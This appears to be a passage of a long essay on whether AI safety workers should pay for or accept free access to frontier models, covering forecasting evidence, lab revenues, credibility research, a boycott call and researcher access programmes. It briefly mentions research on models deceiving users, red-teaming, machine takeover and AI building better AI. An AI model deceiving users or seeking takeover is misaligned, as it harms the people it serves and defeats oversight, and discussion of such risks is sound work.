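Forecasting is a stricter test of whether using a model teaches people about its capabilities, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. However, the available comparisons group forecasters by profession or belief rather than by how much they use AI, so they provide only indirect evidence.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran from 2021 to 2023. AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting events in general) both underestimated progress on benchmarks such as MATH, a set of competition problems. By the second year the machine-learning researchers had improved, but the superforecasters' predictions were still too low. Familiarity with the field apparently helped, but that familiarity includes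 knowing how labs build models and how scores have risen in the past, which people can learn without using the models.

A larger survey had similar results. Epoch AI and its partners checked what 421 people had predicted for the end of 2025. About three quarters had some professional or academic experience in AI, and half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Their median forecasts were close on four of five benchmarks but far too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skills. They predicted a top score of 62 percent, and the best model reached 82 percent. They also underestimated the combined annualised revenue of the three largest independent labs, predicting $16 billion when it was $30.4 billion.

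Epoch's explanation of the Cybench error, based on the few dozen forecasters who gave reasons, is that some failed to extend the existing trend and many thought labs would be reluctant to report high scores for hacking. An evening of using Claude would not have corrected either mistake. Forecasters who expected very powerful AI by 2030 were also no more accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later.

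The survey also shows how much forecasters can learn from an announcement. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, forecasts made before OpenAI announced its o3 model's score in December 2024 were about 30 percent below the final result, and those made afterwards were about 10 percent above it. The announcement, which came months before the public could use o3, made the forecasts more accurate.

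People who presumably have the best access to AI models do not always make different forecasts from everyone else. A March 2026 survey of academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the general public found that the median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 and economic growth of 2.5 percent a year. The survey concerns the economy, and it is too early to know whether the forecasts were right.

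A better test may be possible soon. The Forecasting Research Institute publishes monthly reports, such as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), on a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and skilled forecasters. If the institute recorded how much each member uses AI, it could compare the accuracy of heavy and light users as their forecasts resolve.

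### Learning without a subscription

Published evaluations are free and can improve forecasts, so a safety worker should ask what a subscription would add. These evaluations apply the same tasks to many models, which shows readers how fast AI is improving, something that is hard to judge from daily use. But benchmark tasks tend to be well defined, with quick feedback and one job at a time. METR (2025) noted that experts still disagree considerably about what such measurements imply for the automation of AI research, and neither reading more scores nor chatting with a model for a month would settle that disagreement.

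System cards, the reports that labs publish with new models, can cover dangerous abilities that customers are not supposed to see. Many forecasters in Epoch's survey did not expect models to give novices meaningful help with biological or chemical weapons during 2025, but OpenAI raised its risk level in that area from medium to high. A subscriber could not responsibly have tested for this ability, and the model would usually have refused to help. Labs choose what their system cards include, so an advocate should also look for tests by outside evaluators.

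Public demonstrations show AI doing messy work that lasts for days. Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours describes simulated vending-machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose agents organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He thinks the gap between AI's performance on tidy and messy work is one of the four biggest unresolved questions in forecasting artificial general intelligence. Anyone can follow these projects, which test AI on work that few subscribers would set up themselves. But each project is a single case, and its organisers' choice of software may explain some of its failures.

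Recorded sessions show how often an agent went wrong, what it did next and when a person stepped in, which can't be seen in the finished product. An advocate who cannot program can go through a recording with a programmer's help and see technical work that she wouldn't think to ask an agent to do. People tend to publish their most striking sessions, so she should ask to see a whole day's work, including the failures.

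Unlike these sources, a colleague can answer a safety worker's questions about her own field, but he may also pass on his expectations. He may overestimate how much he gains from the model, and Morabito and colleagues' results suggest that his enthusiasm will affect what she sees if she tries it later. She should ask what he gave the model, how he checked the answer and which tasks he has stopped giving it.

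No source of evidence corrects someone who has already made up their mind about AI. A writer in The Argument complains of analysts who conclude from their hatred of AI that it cannot matter economically, and of others who expect steady gains because they like technology. Sceptics of this kind may already have had a subscription to a model.

Buying a month of access to each new generation of models lets a safety worker choose her own tasks and change them in response to what she sees. It may teach her more about progress than a continuous subscription would. *Get You a Model*, from the blog Dangerous Sincerity, gives the example of someone who uses the original ChatGPT of November 2022 for three days and a December 2025 version for the next three. The difference would be obvious, but people who use each version as it comes out can easily miss it. A worker could keep a fixed set of ten tasks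 and run them on every new generation. Subscribing for three months a year would cost $60 instead of $240 on a $20 monthly plan, or $600 instead of $2,400 on a $200 monthly plan.

She might not need to pay a lab. Software such as OpenCode can run an open-weight model as a programming agent, so she could watch one work in a terminal. A recent open-weight model would be enough to correct an impression based on last year's voice mode, though she couldn't see labs' unreleased models even if she paid.

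A researcher who already pays for an agent because her experiments need it becomes familiar with it through that work, so familiarity does not justify further spending. A forecaster can get most of what he needs from published results, though an occasional month of access could help him check whether the scores match what the models do on his own tasks. An advocate is the most likely of the three to justify a subscription by the familiarity it gives, but she would do well to spend an afternoon watching someone else's agent before buying one.

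## What the labs gain in revenue and credibility

A lab receives a safety worker's money whether or not its model helps her. If she is a known critic of AI, others may also take her purchase as a sign that the lab is trustworthy or that the danger is smaller than she claims.

### How much safety workers pay

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that AI safety had about 1,100 full-time-equivalent workers in 2025, 600 of them in technical research. The same author's estimate for 2022 was 400, which implies growth of about 40 percent a year and, if that continues, roughly 1,500 workers in 2026. The real number is probably higher, because the author worked from a list of known organisations and had not come across others that a reader named. Such lists also tend to miss students, volunteers and academics who do safety work on the side.

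Two thousand is therefore a reasonable round estimate of the number of safety workers. If each paid $200 a month, the labs would receive $4.8 million a year.

Anthropic had to publish its finances before it sold shares to the public in November 2026, so anyone can now compare that sum with its reported revenue. According to The Business Times' *Anthropic prices blockbuster IPO at US$83 a share* (2026), the company's run rate, or annual revenue at its latest pace, was $81 billion on 31 October. If all 2,000 workers bought from Anthropic, their payments would be 0.006 percent of that, or about half an hour of revenue.

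Anthropic's most reliable revenue figure is for 2025, because a company that registers shares has to include audited annual accounts. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026) gives it as $4.6 billion. The 2,000 subscriptions would be about 0.1 percent of that, but Anthropic has since grown too quickly for the comparison to mean much. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and $17.0 billion in the third quarter alone, though Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that these interim figures are unaudited.

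OpenAI has put off going public until 2027, so its revenue figures come mostly from unnamed sources. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) gives its third-quarter revenue, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) puts its annualised revenue at $50 billion at the end of November. If all the subscriptions went to OpenAI, they would be about 0.01 percent of that annualised figure. The two companies calculate revenue differently, but the share is tiny on any of the recent figures.

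Organisations that run thousands of tests or many agents pay much more than a subscription costs, but few figures are public. *Financial Transparency*, from MATS, a charity that trains safety researchers, lists $120,000 worth of ChatGPT Pro and Codex access that OpenAI donated, enough to cover 50 people for a year at $200 a month. METR (2026) disclosed after a security incident that it was not paying for the tokens on one of its API keys. Some of the heaviest users in AI safety therefore add less to the labs' revenue than their usage suggests.

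Token use by the labs' own researchers gives a rough upper limit on what safety workers might spend. According to ITPro's *OpenAI says some researchers are blowing through $7,000 in AI tokens*, OpenAI's researchers use about $600 of tokens a day on average, and some use more than $7,000. The table applies those rates to all 600 technical safety workers for 250 working days. It also includes a lower-spending case, in which 50 safety organisations each spend $500,000 a year on an API.

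| Who pays | Total per year | Share of Anthropic's $81 billion | Time Anthropic takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 people at $20 a month | $480,000 | 0.0006% | 3 minutes |
| 2,000 people at $200 a month | $4.8 million | 0.006% | 31 minutes |
| 50 organisations at $500,000 a year | $25 million | 0.03% | 2.7 hours |
| 600 researchers at $600 a day | $90 million | 0.1% | 9.7 hours |
| 600 researchers at $7,000 a day | $1.05 billion | 1.3% | 4.7 days |

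The last row is unrealistic because it assumes that every technical safety worker spends as much as the heaviest users at a company that runs its own models, which few safety organisations could afford. The fourth row is a more plausible picture of where agent-run research could lead. In that row, safety workers pay almost 19 times as much as in the 200-dollar case, so even if a worker's subscription is harmless, her organisation's API bill may not be.

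### Whether the labs need the money

Anthropic held $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) reports that among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had more. Muppidi and Hirsch point out in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business* that the interest alone came to more than $1 billion in the first half of the year. That is about $5.5 million a day, which is more than 2,000 safety workers on the $200-a-month plan would pay in a year.

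Anthropic has since raised far more, selling about 956 million new shares at $83 each for $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI said it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of the third quarter.

However, both companies have promised to spend much more than they have. Rijo reports that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing, total about $895 billion over the next two decades. Anthropic can cancel some of these contracts, such as a SpaceX deal it can end from 2027 with 90 days' notice, but it has to pay for others whether or not it uses the computing power. Understanding AI concludes that Anthropic's annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup that spending. OpenAI has committed to spend around $750 billion by the end of the decade, and CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026*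 (2026) cites a report that the company will use up another $40 billion in 2027.

The labs can make such promises because investors expect their revenue to keep growing. Transformer's *The two fronts in the OpenAI and Anthropic battle* argues that the labs' share offerings will depend on investors believing in a massive return, and that those offerings will probably determine whether the labs can keep developing stronger models. OpenAI's autumn fits this argument. Its annualised revenue stayed flat for two months and ended November nearly 20 percent below its internal outlook. According to Hindustan Times, investors grew more worried about OpenAI's finances, and the company had recently cut the size of its latest funding round and lowered its target valuation. The article doesn't establish that slow sales caused the cut, but investors were evidently watching sales. The labs have plenty of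 capital partly because customers pay, so their wealth doesn't show that those payments are irrelevant.

Anthropic's offering also allows a rough check on Dickens's estimate that a dollar of revenue leads to between $0.35 and $1.40 of additional spending. Before it set its final price, Anthropic was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion, which is about $17 for every dollar of its run rate, compared with Dickens's $7. It then sold new shares worth about 6 percent of that valuation. Multiplying the two gives

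*$17.3 × 0.057 ≈ $0.98 of new capital per dollar of annual revenue,*

which falls within Dickens's range. At that rate, $4.8 million of subscriptions would bring Anthropic another $4.7 million from investors.

This is an average over all of Anthropic's revenue, and a safety worker's subscription probably brings in less. Investors are paying for growth, and most of that comes from businesses. Five customers supplied about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $8.3 billion, while the 2,000 subscribers would have paid $3.6 million. Investors who know what the five customers spent learn almost nothing from the subscriptions about whether AI sells. A subscription was better evidence of "willingness to pay" in the early days of ChatGPT, when nobody knew how many people would pay for a chatbot.

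A new subscriber adds to growth once, a cancellation reduces it, and someone who has subscribed for years adds nothing to it. Even so, OpenAI would have needed about 5 million more people on its $200 plan to make up its November shortfall of roughly $12 billion.

### A small share of a large harm

Someone who thinks AI could kill billions of people shouldn't ignore a contribution to that risk just because it is small. The harm is also closely connected to what the money pays for. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the share filing that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", which means using its AI to build better AI, and that the company says it will lose to rivals if it fails. Rijo quotes an addition to the filing in which Anthropic warned that it "may imminently" see AI dramatically accelerate progress, as its safety policy defines such acceleration.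 Many safety workers fear the use of AI to build better AI more than any other process.

Providing 0.006 percent of a lab's revenue does not mean adding 0.006 percent of the risk. If Anthropic's progress depended entirely on its revenue and rose in proportion to it, a year of payments from all 2,000 workers would bring its work forward by about half an hour, or an hour if investors matched the money. The true figure is probably smaller, because Anthropic already has more cash than it can quickly spend and doubling a research budget does not usually double the pace of research.

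If AI risk is enormous, work that reduces it is also worth more. In the earlier example, a researcher got about 9 percent more done with a paid model than with a free one. Across 2,000 people, that would add 180 person-years of safety work annually. Speeding up one lab by an hour seems unlikely to do more damage than that work can prevent, unless the extra work is nearly worthless or itself helps the labs, as reinforcement learning from human feedback did.

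The case for using frontier AI is weaker for an organisation with a large API bill, because it gives the lab more revenue. It may also gain little from using a frontier model instead of an open-weight one if its work has a clear score to optimise.

A safety worker who is still uneasy could offset her payment with a donation. For a $200-a-month plan, Dickens's median estimate implies giving $144 a year, and his average implies $2,088, nearly as much as the subscription costs. She might reasonably consider the first amount negligible and the second a reason to consider a cheaper plan.

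### Whether other buyers would take her place

Defenders of buying sometimes add that if a safety worker cancelled, someone else would use the computing power she freed. This is true if a lab has more demand than it can serve, and Anthropic seems to have been in roughly that position in the third quarter of 2026. It spent $5.0 billion on computing power under short-term commitments, which cost significantly more than its multi-year contracts. Rijo reports that the company attributed its $567 million operating loss mainly to this and to charges for a donation programme. A lab that rents expensive computers to keep up with demand may even lose money on a heavy user who pays a flat monthly fee.

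But Anthropic cannot cancel much of its long-term capacity. If demand weakened, it would have to pay for that capacity anyway, so nearly all of each remaining subscriber's fee would be a net gain. Understanding AI raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code and Anthropic's other products is nearing saturation, although Anthropic's run rate grew by another $10 billion in October.

OpenAI was already closer to this position in the autumn. Hindustan Times attributes OpenAI's flat revenue largely to a disappointing new model, GPT-6.2, so other customers were probably not waiting to take a safety worker's place. Whether safety workers can defend their use by saying that other customers would replace them therefore depends on the lab and the month.

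Supporters of this defence rarely mention that, where capacity really is fixed, a safety worker who runs agents all night takes computing power from other customers. Her usage therefore affects the world more than her money does. Whether that is good depends on what the other customers would have done with that computing power.

### What a critic's purchase says to other people

A known critic's use of a product can influence the public in ways that an ordinary subscriber's can't. If a researcher who warns about catastrophe uses it every day, people may conclude that the danger can't be that serious. This confuses the danger of using today's models with the danger of developing stronger ones, which is what her warnings are usually about. But her listeners may not make the distinction unless she does.

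A safety researcher's choice of lab can also support a company's image. Anthropic sells itself partly on safety, to investors as well as customers. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal form as "consistent with our commitment" to AI safety and responsibility. Transformer notes that a dispute with the US Department of Defense let Anthropic present itself as the more moral company, even though its technology is part of the systems used to wage a war. A safety researcher who announces that she has switched from OpenAI to Claude gives that image credibility that the company could not buy through advertising.

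Anthropic's gain from this depends on how accurate the picture is. Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, complains that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly, plays down the danger, and understates how much the company would sacrifice for safety. Muppidi and Hirsch found that 94 of its 335 pages cover risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". These accounts are compatible because companies list risks in such documents to protect themselves from lawsuits. If the filing reassures investors more than it should, a critic who praises the company without mentioning her disagreements with it adds to the problem.

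A critic who pays a lab may also look like a hypocrite, and the best evidence on how much this hurts her credibility and influence comes from climate research. *Statements about climate researchers' carbon footprints affect their credibility and the impact of their advice* (Attari, Krantz and Weber, 2016) used online surveys that varied what participants learned about the energy use of a climate researcher who recommended saving energy. When the researcher's energy use was high, participants found the researcher less credible and were less inclined to follow the advice.

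In a 2019 follow-up, *Climate change communicators' carbon footprints affect their audience's policy support*, the same three researchers found that the effect extended to support for the public policies the speaker advocated. This is closer to the position of an AI advocate, who usually asks for laws rather than changes in personal behaviour. They also found that speakers who had since cut their footprint lost much less credibility. An advocate who once paid for the most expensive plan and then gave it up might therefore recover most of her lost credibility.

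There are reasons to expect a weaker effect for AI. Many people think using AI makes someone a better judge of it, whereas few think flying makes someone a better climate scientist. The public also knows roughly which activities emit a lot of carbon, but probably has a much vaguer idea of how a subscription contributes to AI risk. Participants in the climate studies read short descriptions of a researcher whose other work they did not know, whereas listeners can weigh a prominent AI critic's record against her purchases.

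There seems to be no comparable experiment on AI advocates, though one would be cheap to run. Researchers could show people the same speech by someone who calls for a halt to frontier development, but tell different groups that the speaker pays a lab for the strongest model, uses only free or open-weight models, or refuses to use AI. They would tell another group nothing about her AI use. They would need to ask separately whether she seems sincere and whether she seems to know the subject, rather than ask only about credibility, because paying might lower the first rating and raise the second.

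Refusing to use AI could reduce a safety worker's credibility. Listeners may suspect that someone who has never used a frontier model is repeating what she has read, and a lab's representative in the same debate can ask her when she last tried one. She can prepare for this without subscribing continuously, and since most of her audience does not pay for AI either, she is unlikely to seem out of touch to them. The risk is greater with officials and journalists who use paid models every day.

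Psychological research on hypocrisy suggests that openness helps. In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argued that people dislike hypocrites because condemning a behaviour implies that you don't engage in it. In their experiments, participants did not negatively judge people who condemned a behaviour but admitted to it. Admitting to an unrelated fault did not help. A critic who says "I pay Anthropic for this, and I would still support a law that stopped it" is making the kind of admission that worked in those experiments, unlike one who only says that nobody is perfect.

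### Campaign groups

Whether to use frontier AI is a most delicate question for groups such as PauseAI, ControlAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which want governments to halt or forbid the development of superintelligent AI. Their central demands concern what labs may build, so a staff member who pays for Claude does not contradict them, just as a driver can campaign for lower speed limits without giving up her car. A change in the law would bind everyone, whereas one staff member's decision not to use Claude before then would delay the labs by a fraction of a second.

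But the demands don't settle what the staff should buy, and outsiders cannot easily tell how the groups handle this. If a group calling for a halt spends thousands of dollars a month with the labs, a journalist who finds out could make a news story of it, even if the group's reasons are good. The group could prevent this by publishing which models its staff use, what for, and what it pays. Some people and organisations in AI safety already disclose such things. Dickens published his Claude subscription alongside his estimate of the harm, and MATS lists OpenAI's donation on a public page. Disclosing a gift raises further questions, since a lab can also use its gifts to researchers for publicity.

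By contrast, if groups that ask the public to stop using AI pay a lab for a frontier model, they are doing what they ask others not to do, so the climate evidence applies to them almost directly.

### Gary Marcus's call for a boycott

In September 2026 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, asked the public to boycott generative AI. *The Case for Boycotting Generative AI* (Marcus, 2026) argued that the frontier labs are knowingly doing something irreversible and dangerous without public consent, and that neither they nor the government has a serious plan for the risks. Marcus was responding partly to a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, that drew more than 20 million views. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence.

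Marcus does not share Hubinger's fear of extinction. He expects people to survive even an attempted takeover by machines, because they are too spread out and resilient to eliminate. He worries instead about catastrophes such as pathogens designed with AI, wars that AI-generated disinformation starts or escalates, and attacks on critical infrastructure. He thinks the danger comes from people giving machines power that they are too unreliable to be trusted with, rather than from machines being too intelligent.

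His proposed boycott is temporary, and he would lift it if the labs reformed. He wants them to stop building, or at least deploying, what he calls incorrigible AI, meaning AI that people cannot trust or align with human values, and to stop giving it access to the internet until there are better technical and political answers. He calls the boycott a last resort because he would prefer government action but has lost faith in getting it. He answers the objection that China would carry on regardless by saying it is time to make a deal with China.

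The revenue figures do not resolve the problem his argument poses for safety workers. Safety workers can fairly say that their own payments are negligible, but so can almost everyone else, and a boycott works only if many of these people join. About 3.4 million people would have to cancel 20-dollar monthly plans to remove 1 percent of Anthropic's run rate, and a boycott could not affect most of the company's income unless businesses joined. The safety field is far too small to matter as a group of customers. It could matter more as an example, because people deciding whether to give up a useful tool will notice whether those who call it dangerous have done so.

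In *The growing AI backlash*, Marcus himself wrote that generative AI has clear value in coding and perhaps a handful of other areas, such as brainstorming, but is a net negative for society elsewhere. Technical researchers who program with Claude Code would therefore be among those who give up the most by joining a boycott. But a boycott that exempted everyone with a good use for AI would leave out the customers the labs most want to keep.

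A safety worker could reply that her case is different because her use serves the boycott's purpose. That may be true of a researcher who tests whether models deceive their users, but the argument is weaker for a policy analyst who uses Claude to shorten memos. Outsiders would also find the claim hard to verify, and many other customers believe their work is important too.

Switching labs would not satisfy Marcus either. He listed the QuitGPT movement, a campaign against one company's product, as a sign of the backlash, but he objects to generative AI as a whole. His objection is to systems built around language models, which would seem to include open-weight ones. A safety worker who moved to an open-weight model would stop paying the labs, which removes the harm that concerns Dickens, but she would still be using technology that Marcus considers untrustworthy. She could join a boycott of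 the labs on her own terms, provided she said which boycott she had joined.

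## Free credits and invited access from the labs

A safety worker who objects to paying a lab may still be able to use its models, because the labs give some access away. OpenAI and Anthropic grant API credits to researchers, OpenAI gives scientists free ChatGPT accounts, and both companies have let a few outside evaluators study models and records that aren't available to customers. But the labs decide who gets this access and on what terms.

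### The programmes and their terms

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 of API credits for use on any of the company's public models over 12 months. OpenAI wants to support research on topics including alignment, interpretability, misuse, fairness and the effects of AI on society, and is especially interested in researchers with little money or institutional backing. But according to the *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, applicants need an active affiliation with a university or other research organisation, or must come from a nonprofit that does research, so an unaffiliated alignment researcher would not qualify. A campaign group could apply for a research project but not for help with its daily operations.

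OpenAI reviews applications once a quarter, and successful applicants usually wait another four to six weeks for the credits. A researcher who applies in January may not get credits until May. She can apply again if she needs more, but OpenAI won't reinstate expired credits or transfer credits to a new university if she changes jobs.

Anthropic reviews applications to its External Researcher Access Program every month. According to Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026), successful applicants receive $1,000 in credits, or more in rare cases, for work on safety and alignment topics that the company considers high priority. The credits work only through the API, so they don't replace a chat subscription. Anthropic receives thousands of applications a month, reserves the right to reject any of them for any reason, and does not reply to rejected applicants.

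A grant of this size pays for a modest project. It would cover slightly more agent time than Chen and colleagues allowed for each alignment failure, but only a third of the API use Kirgis and colleagues budgeted for each paper.

Fellowships offer more support than free credits, and fellows depend on the lab for income as well as tools. Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* describes a six-month programme, from September 2026 to February 2027, in which OpenAI gives outside researchers a stipend, model access and technical support. OpenAI expects each fellow to produce work such as a paper, a benchmark or a dataset. Anthropic's fellows programme provides funding, mentors and computing power. Fellows usually have no authority over product releases, and OpenAI has not explained how its fellows' findings would affect its decisions.

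In mid-2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI companies and found credit programmes for safety researchers only at OpenAI and Anthropic. Google DeepMind contributed mainly by supplying many mentors for MATS. The institute found no funding or mentoring at Meta, xAI, DeepSeek or Zhipu AI. But Meta, DeepSeek and Zhipu had released the weights of their best models, which are more useful to interpretability researchers than credits for models whose internals they can't inspect.

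The largest giveaway is meant for scientific research in general rather than safety research. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Accelerating scientific discovery with ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* promised 100,000 scientists, mathematicians and engineers free access to ChatGPT through 2027, as part of a commitment of more than $250 million to outside science. Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026) reported that the accounts would include the company's most advanced models. Each successful applicant could invite four colleagues. Within two weeks OpenAI had received more than 13,000 applications, representing up to 65,000 seats, and decided to fill the first 10,000 seats by lottery.

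In November, OpenAI's *Broadening access to AI for scientists* raised the target to 200,000 researchers and announced 50,000 new grants, first come, first served, with applications opening on 23 November. But each grant is now smaller. The July accounts came with GPT-5.6 Sol Pro, then OpenAI's best model, and higher usage limits. Grants approved after 16 November consist of three seats on ChatGPT Plus, a cheaper plan, for up to 12 months, according to *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers*.

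Few safety workers can apply to the programme. OpenAI accepts research faculty and postdoctoral researchers who have published in the past three years in one of seven fields, which include computer science but not law, philosophy or the social sciences. A professor who works on alignment could get three free seats, but an evaluator at a nonprofit or a policy analyst at a think tank could not. One advantage over the API credits, for those who qualify, is that OpenAI is not choosing among safety projects.

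### Who gains from a free credit

Suppose a researcher spends all of a $1,000 credit, and running the models costs the lab $400 (an assumed figure, since the real cost varies with the model and how she uses it). The lab loses $400, whereas it would have made $600 if she had bought the same API use. The credit therefore leaves the lab $1,000 worse off than if she had paid, and $400 worse off than if she had used an open-weight model.

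| What the researcher does | Lab's revenue | Lab's cost | Lab's gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys $1,000 of API use | $1,000 | $400 | +$600 |
| Uses a $1,000 credit, then stops | $0 | $400 | −$400 |
| Uses the credit, then buys $667 of API use | $667 | $667 | $0 |
| Uses the credit, then buys $2,000 of API use | $2,000 | $1,200 | +$800 |
| Uses an open-weight model elsewhere | $0 | $0 | $0 |

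The third and fourth rows assume that she would not have bought the extra API use without the credit. In general,

*lab's gain = 0.6 × later paid use caused by the credit + value of publicity − $400.*

If the credit brings no publicity, the lab breaks even when it leads to $667 of later sales. The threshold is lower if revenue attracts investment. If each dollar of revenue brings $0.35 to $1.40 of extra spending, which is Dickens's range, the lab would have more to spend than before once she had bought between $200 and $421 of API use.

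A researcher could easily need more access after her free credits run out. She has written her code for one company's models, and reviewers may ask for another round of experiments on the same model. If she can't wait months for a new grant, she will probably pay. OpenAI requires researchers on its free tier to register a payment card before they can qualify for higher rate limits, so their accounts are ready for paid use. Anthropic reminds applicants who can't wait for its monthly review that they can buy credits in the meantime. The programme receives thousands of applications a month, so it could bring in some paying customers even among the people it rejects.

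The same calculation applies to OpenAI's academic accounts. If a Plus seat is worth $20 a month and serving it costs 40 percent of that, three free seats cost OpenAI $288 a year. Each paid seat would earn it $144 a year, so two later one-year subscriptions would cover that cost. Universities might also buy plans for whole departments that have become used to ChatGPT.

Labs also gain publicity from free access, though its value is harder to estimate. On the day it expanded the academic programme, OpenAI released *Science at the Frontier*, a study of how more than 1,800 scientists had used their free accounts. The study prominently reported that 98 percent of the scientists surveyed expected AI to speed up discovery in their field. NDTV's *OpenAI Offers Free ChatGPT Plus To Indian Researchers For 1 Year* reports that respondents also thought the same work would have taken them 1.9 times as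 long without AI. Only 251 of the about 20,000 people who had joined the programme took the survey. They were judging their own speed, which METR's trial found people do badly, and a product that its maker had given them.

The August lottery could have produced much better evidence than OpenAI's survey, which asked people to imagine working without AI. OpenAI could compare the later work of eligible applicants who won a seat with that of eligible applicants who didn't. Those who lost would have kept using whatever they already used, including free and paid AI, so the comparison would come close to measuring the extra gain from a seat. The November round can't easily support such a comparison, because people who apply within the first hours probably differ from those who apply later.

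If a lab is short of computing power, a credit costs it more than $400, because it could have sold the same capacity for $1,000. If the lab takes the capacity from training, the credit delays its next model by too little to measure. Someone who wants frontier development to slow down might welcome either effect, but a free user, like a paying one, may displace a customer whose work is more valuable than hers.

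An incident at METR shows how large free use can become. In March 2026 an attacker stole an API key from a researcher's badly secured project and used it for three weeks, consuming about $600,000 worth of credits that an AI company, which METR did not name, had granted for free. METR was slow to notice partly because its evaluations routinely use huge numbers of tokens, and partly because it was not paying, so no bill limited usage. It has since added spending alerts where it can.

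On the same assumption about costs, the theft cost the company $240,000 in computing power. Anthropic earns that in about a minute and a half at its October pace, so neither free credits nor the safety field's subscriptions can seriously affect a lab's finances. A researcher deciding whether to accept a credit should worry more about its effect on her work.

### What the lab controls

For *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), Harrington and Vermeulen studied the access programmes of six AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and interviewed outside researchers. They concluded that the companies can, as gatekeepers, favour research that fits their own priorities or poses less of a commercial threat. They also found that the companies might have too few staff selecting applicants, or be too secretive about the process, for people to trust their choices.

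Under current rules, Anthropic funds the topics it rates as high priority, and OpenAI checks whether each proposal fits its research priorities. A researcher could get credits to test a new method for detecting deception, but she might be less likely to get them for a project meant to show that a lab's published safety commitments are worthless. This doesn't mean that either company turns down its critics, but Anthropic doesn't explain its refusals, so a critic it rejects can't tell whether the reason was her conclusions, a weak proposal or the number of applicants.

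A grant also doesn't exempt a researcher from the ordinary terms of use. This matters most in red-teaming, where researchers try to make a model misbehave. Anthropic's enforcement team treats grantees like everyone else and takes action when an account sends too many forbidden requests. Researchers who already work closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption, and those who specialise in breaking safeguards can apply to a separate bounty programme. OpenAI tells researchers to appeal through its help centre if it has suspended them by mistake.

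Someone who wants to test how a model handles dangerous requests may need a contact inside the company, which a well-connected researcher in San Francisco probably has and a doctoral student elsewhere probably doesn't. Harrington and Vermeulen found that few companies had adequate appeals processes, and that legal protections might be too weak to keep researchers from avoiding this work.

Researchers who pay for access face the same rules and can also lose their accounts, so the risk of suspension is only partly a drawback of credits. But suspension is worse for a grantee, because she can't simply move her credits to another lab, and if she has planned a year's work around one lab's models, it could end her project. She can reduce the risk by writing her experiments to run on several models, including at least one open-weight model.

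Taking credits can also make a researcher look beholden to the lab, even if it doesn't influence her. Readers who learn that OpenAI paid for a study of its own models may discount the study if it is reassuring, and may suspect that she softened it if it is critical. There is little direct evidence on whether credits change what researchers publish. The labs could help to find out by letting outsiders compare what successful and unsuccessful applicants later wrote.

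These are reasons to change how labs hand out access, but they don't show that researchers should refuse it. Harrington and Vermeulen's first recommendation was that companies subsidise API access, because thorough research on closed models is expensive and the cost shuts people out. Without credits, testing would shift towards labs and well-funded organisations and away from the people OpenAI says it most wants to support, those early in their careers with little money. Nothing in either company's description of its credit programme requires grantees to get its approval for their findings, although OpenAI asks applicants to read its publication policy. If a $1,000 credit leads to one published finding that a lab would rather have kept quiet, the public has probably gained.

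Harrington and Vermeulen therefore proposed ways to preserve researchers' access while reducing companies' control over it. Companies would offer good-faith researchers a safe harbour, a promise not to sue them or close their accounts for testing that follows agreed rules. They would also hear researchers' appeals quickly and tell them when a model has changed, since researchers can't repeat an experiment on a model that the company has silently replaced. Governments would set up an access programme with an independent body as intermediary between researchers and companies.

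European law already has a similar arrangement for large online platforms. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets researchers request data from platforms to study systemic risks, and two campaign organisations used it to ask Microsoft about public use of its Copilot assistant. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to test them for serious risks, but it sets no minimum access for outside researchers. Labs could still pay for an independent programme, but they would no longer choose who gets access. A researcher in such a programme could criticise a lab without feeling indebted to it or worrying about her next application.

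### How evaluators handle payment and gifts

Organisations that test AI models have had to decide what they will accept from labs. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and can't accept donations from employees of frontier labs. It does use "significant free tokens" from the companies for evaluations, other research and engineering, so its staff both study the models and use them to write software.

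Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, has publicly listed free model access among the organisation's conflicting incentives, along with donations from individual lab employees, which METR accepted at the time within limits. METR has since ruled out those donations but still accepts free tokens, possibly because they would be expensive to replace. If METR ordinarily uses enough tokens for $600,000 of theft to go unnoticed for three weeks, buying its usual amount at list price could consume much of a nonprofit's budget. METR says it tries to reduce conflicts of interest where possible and discloses the remaining ones in its assessments.

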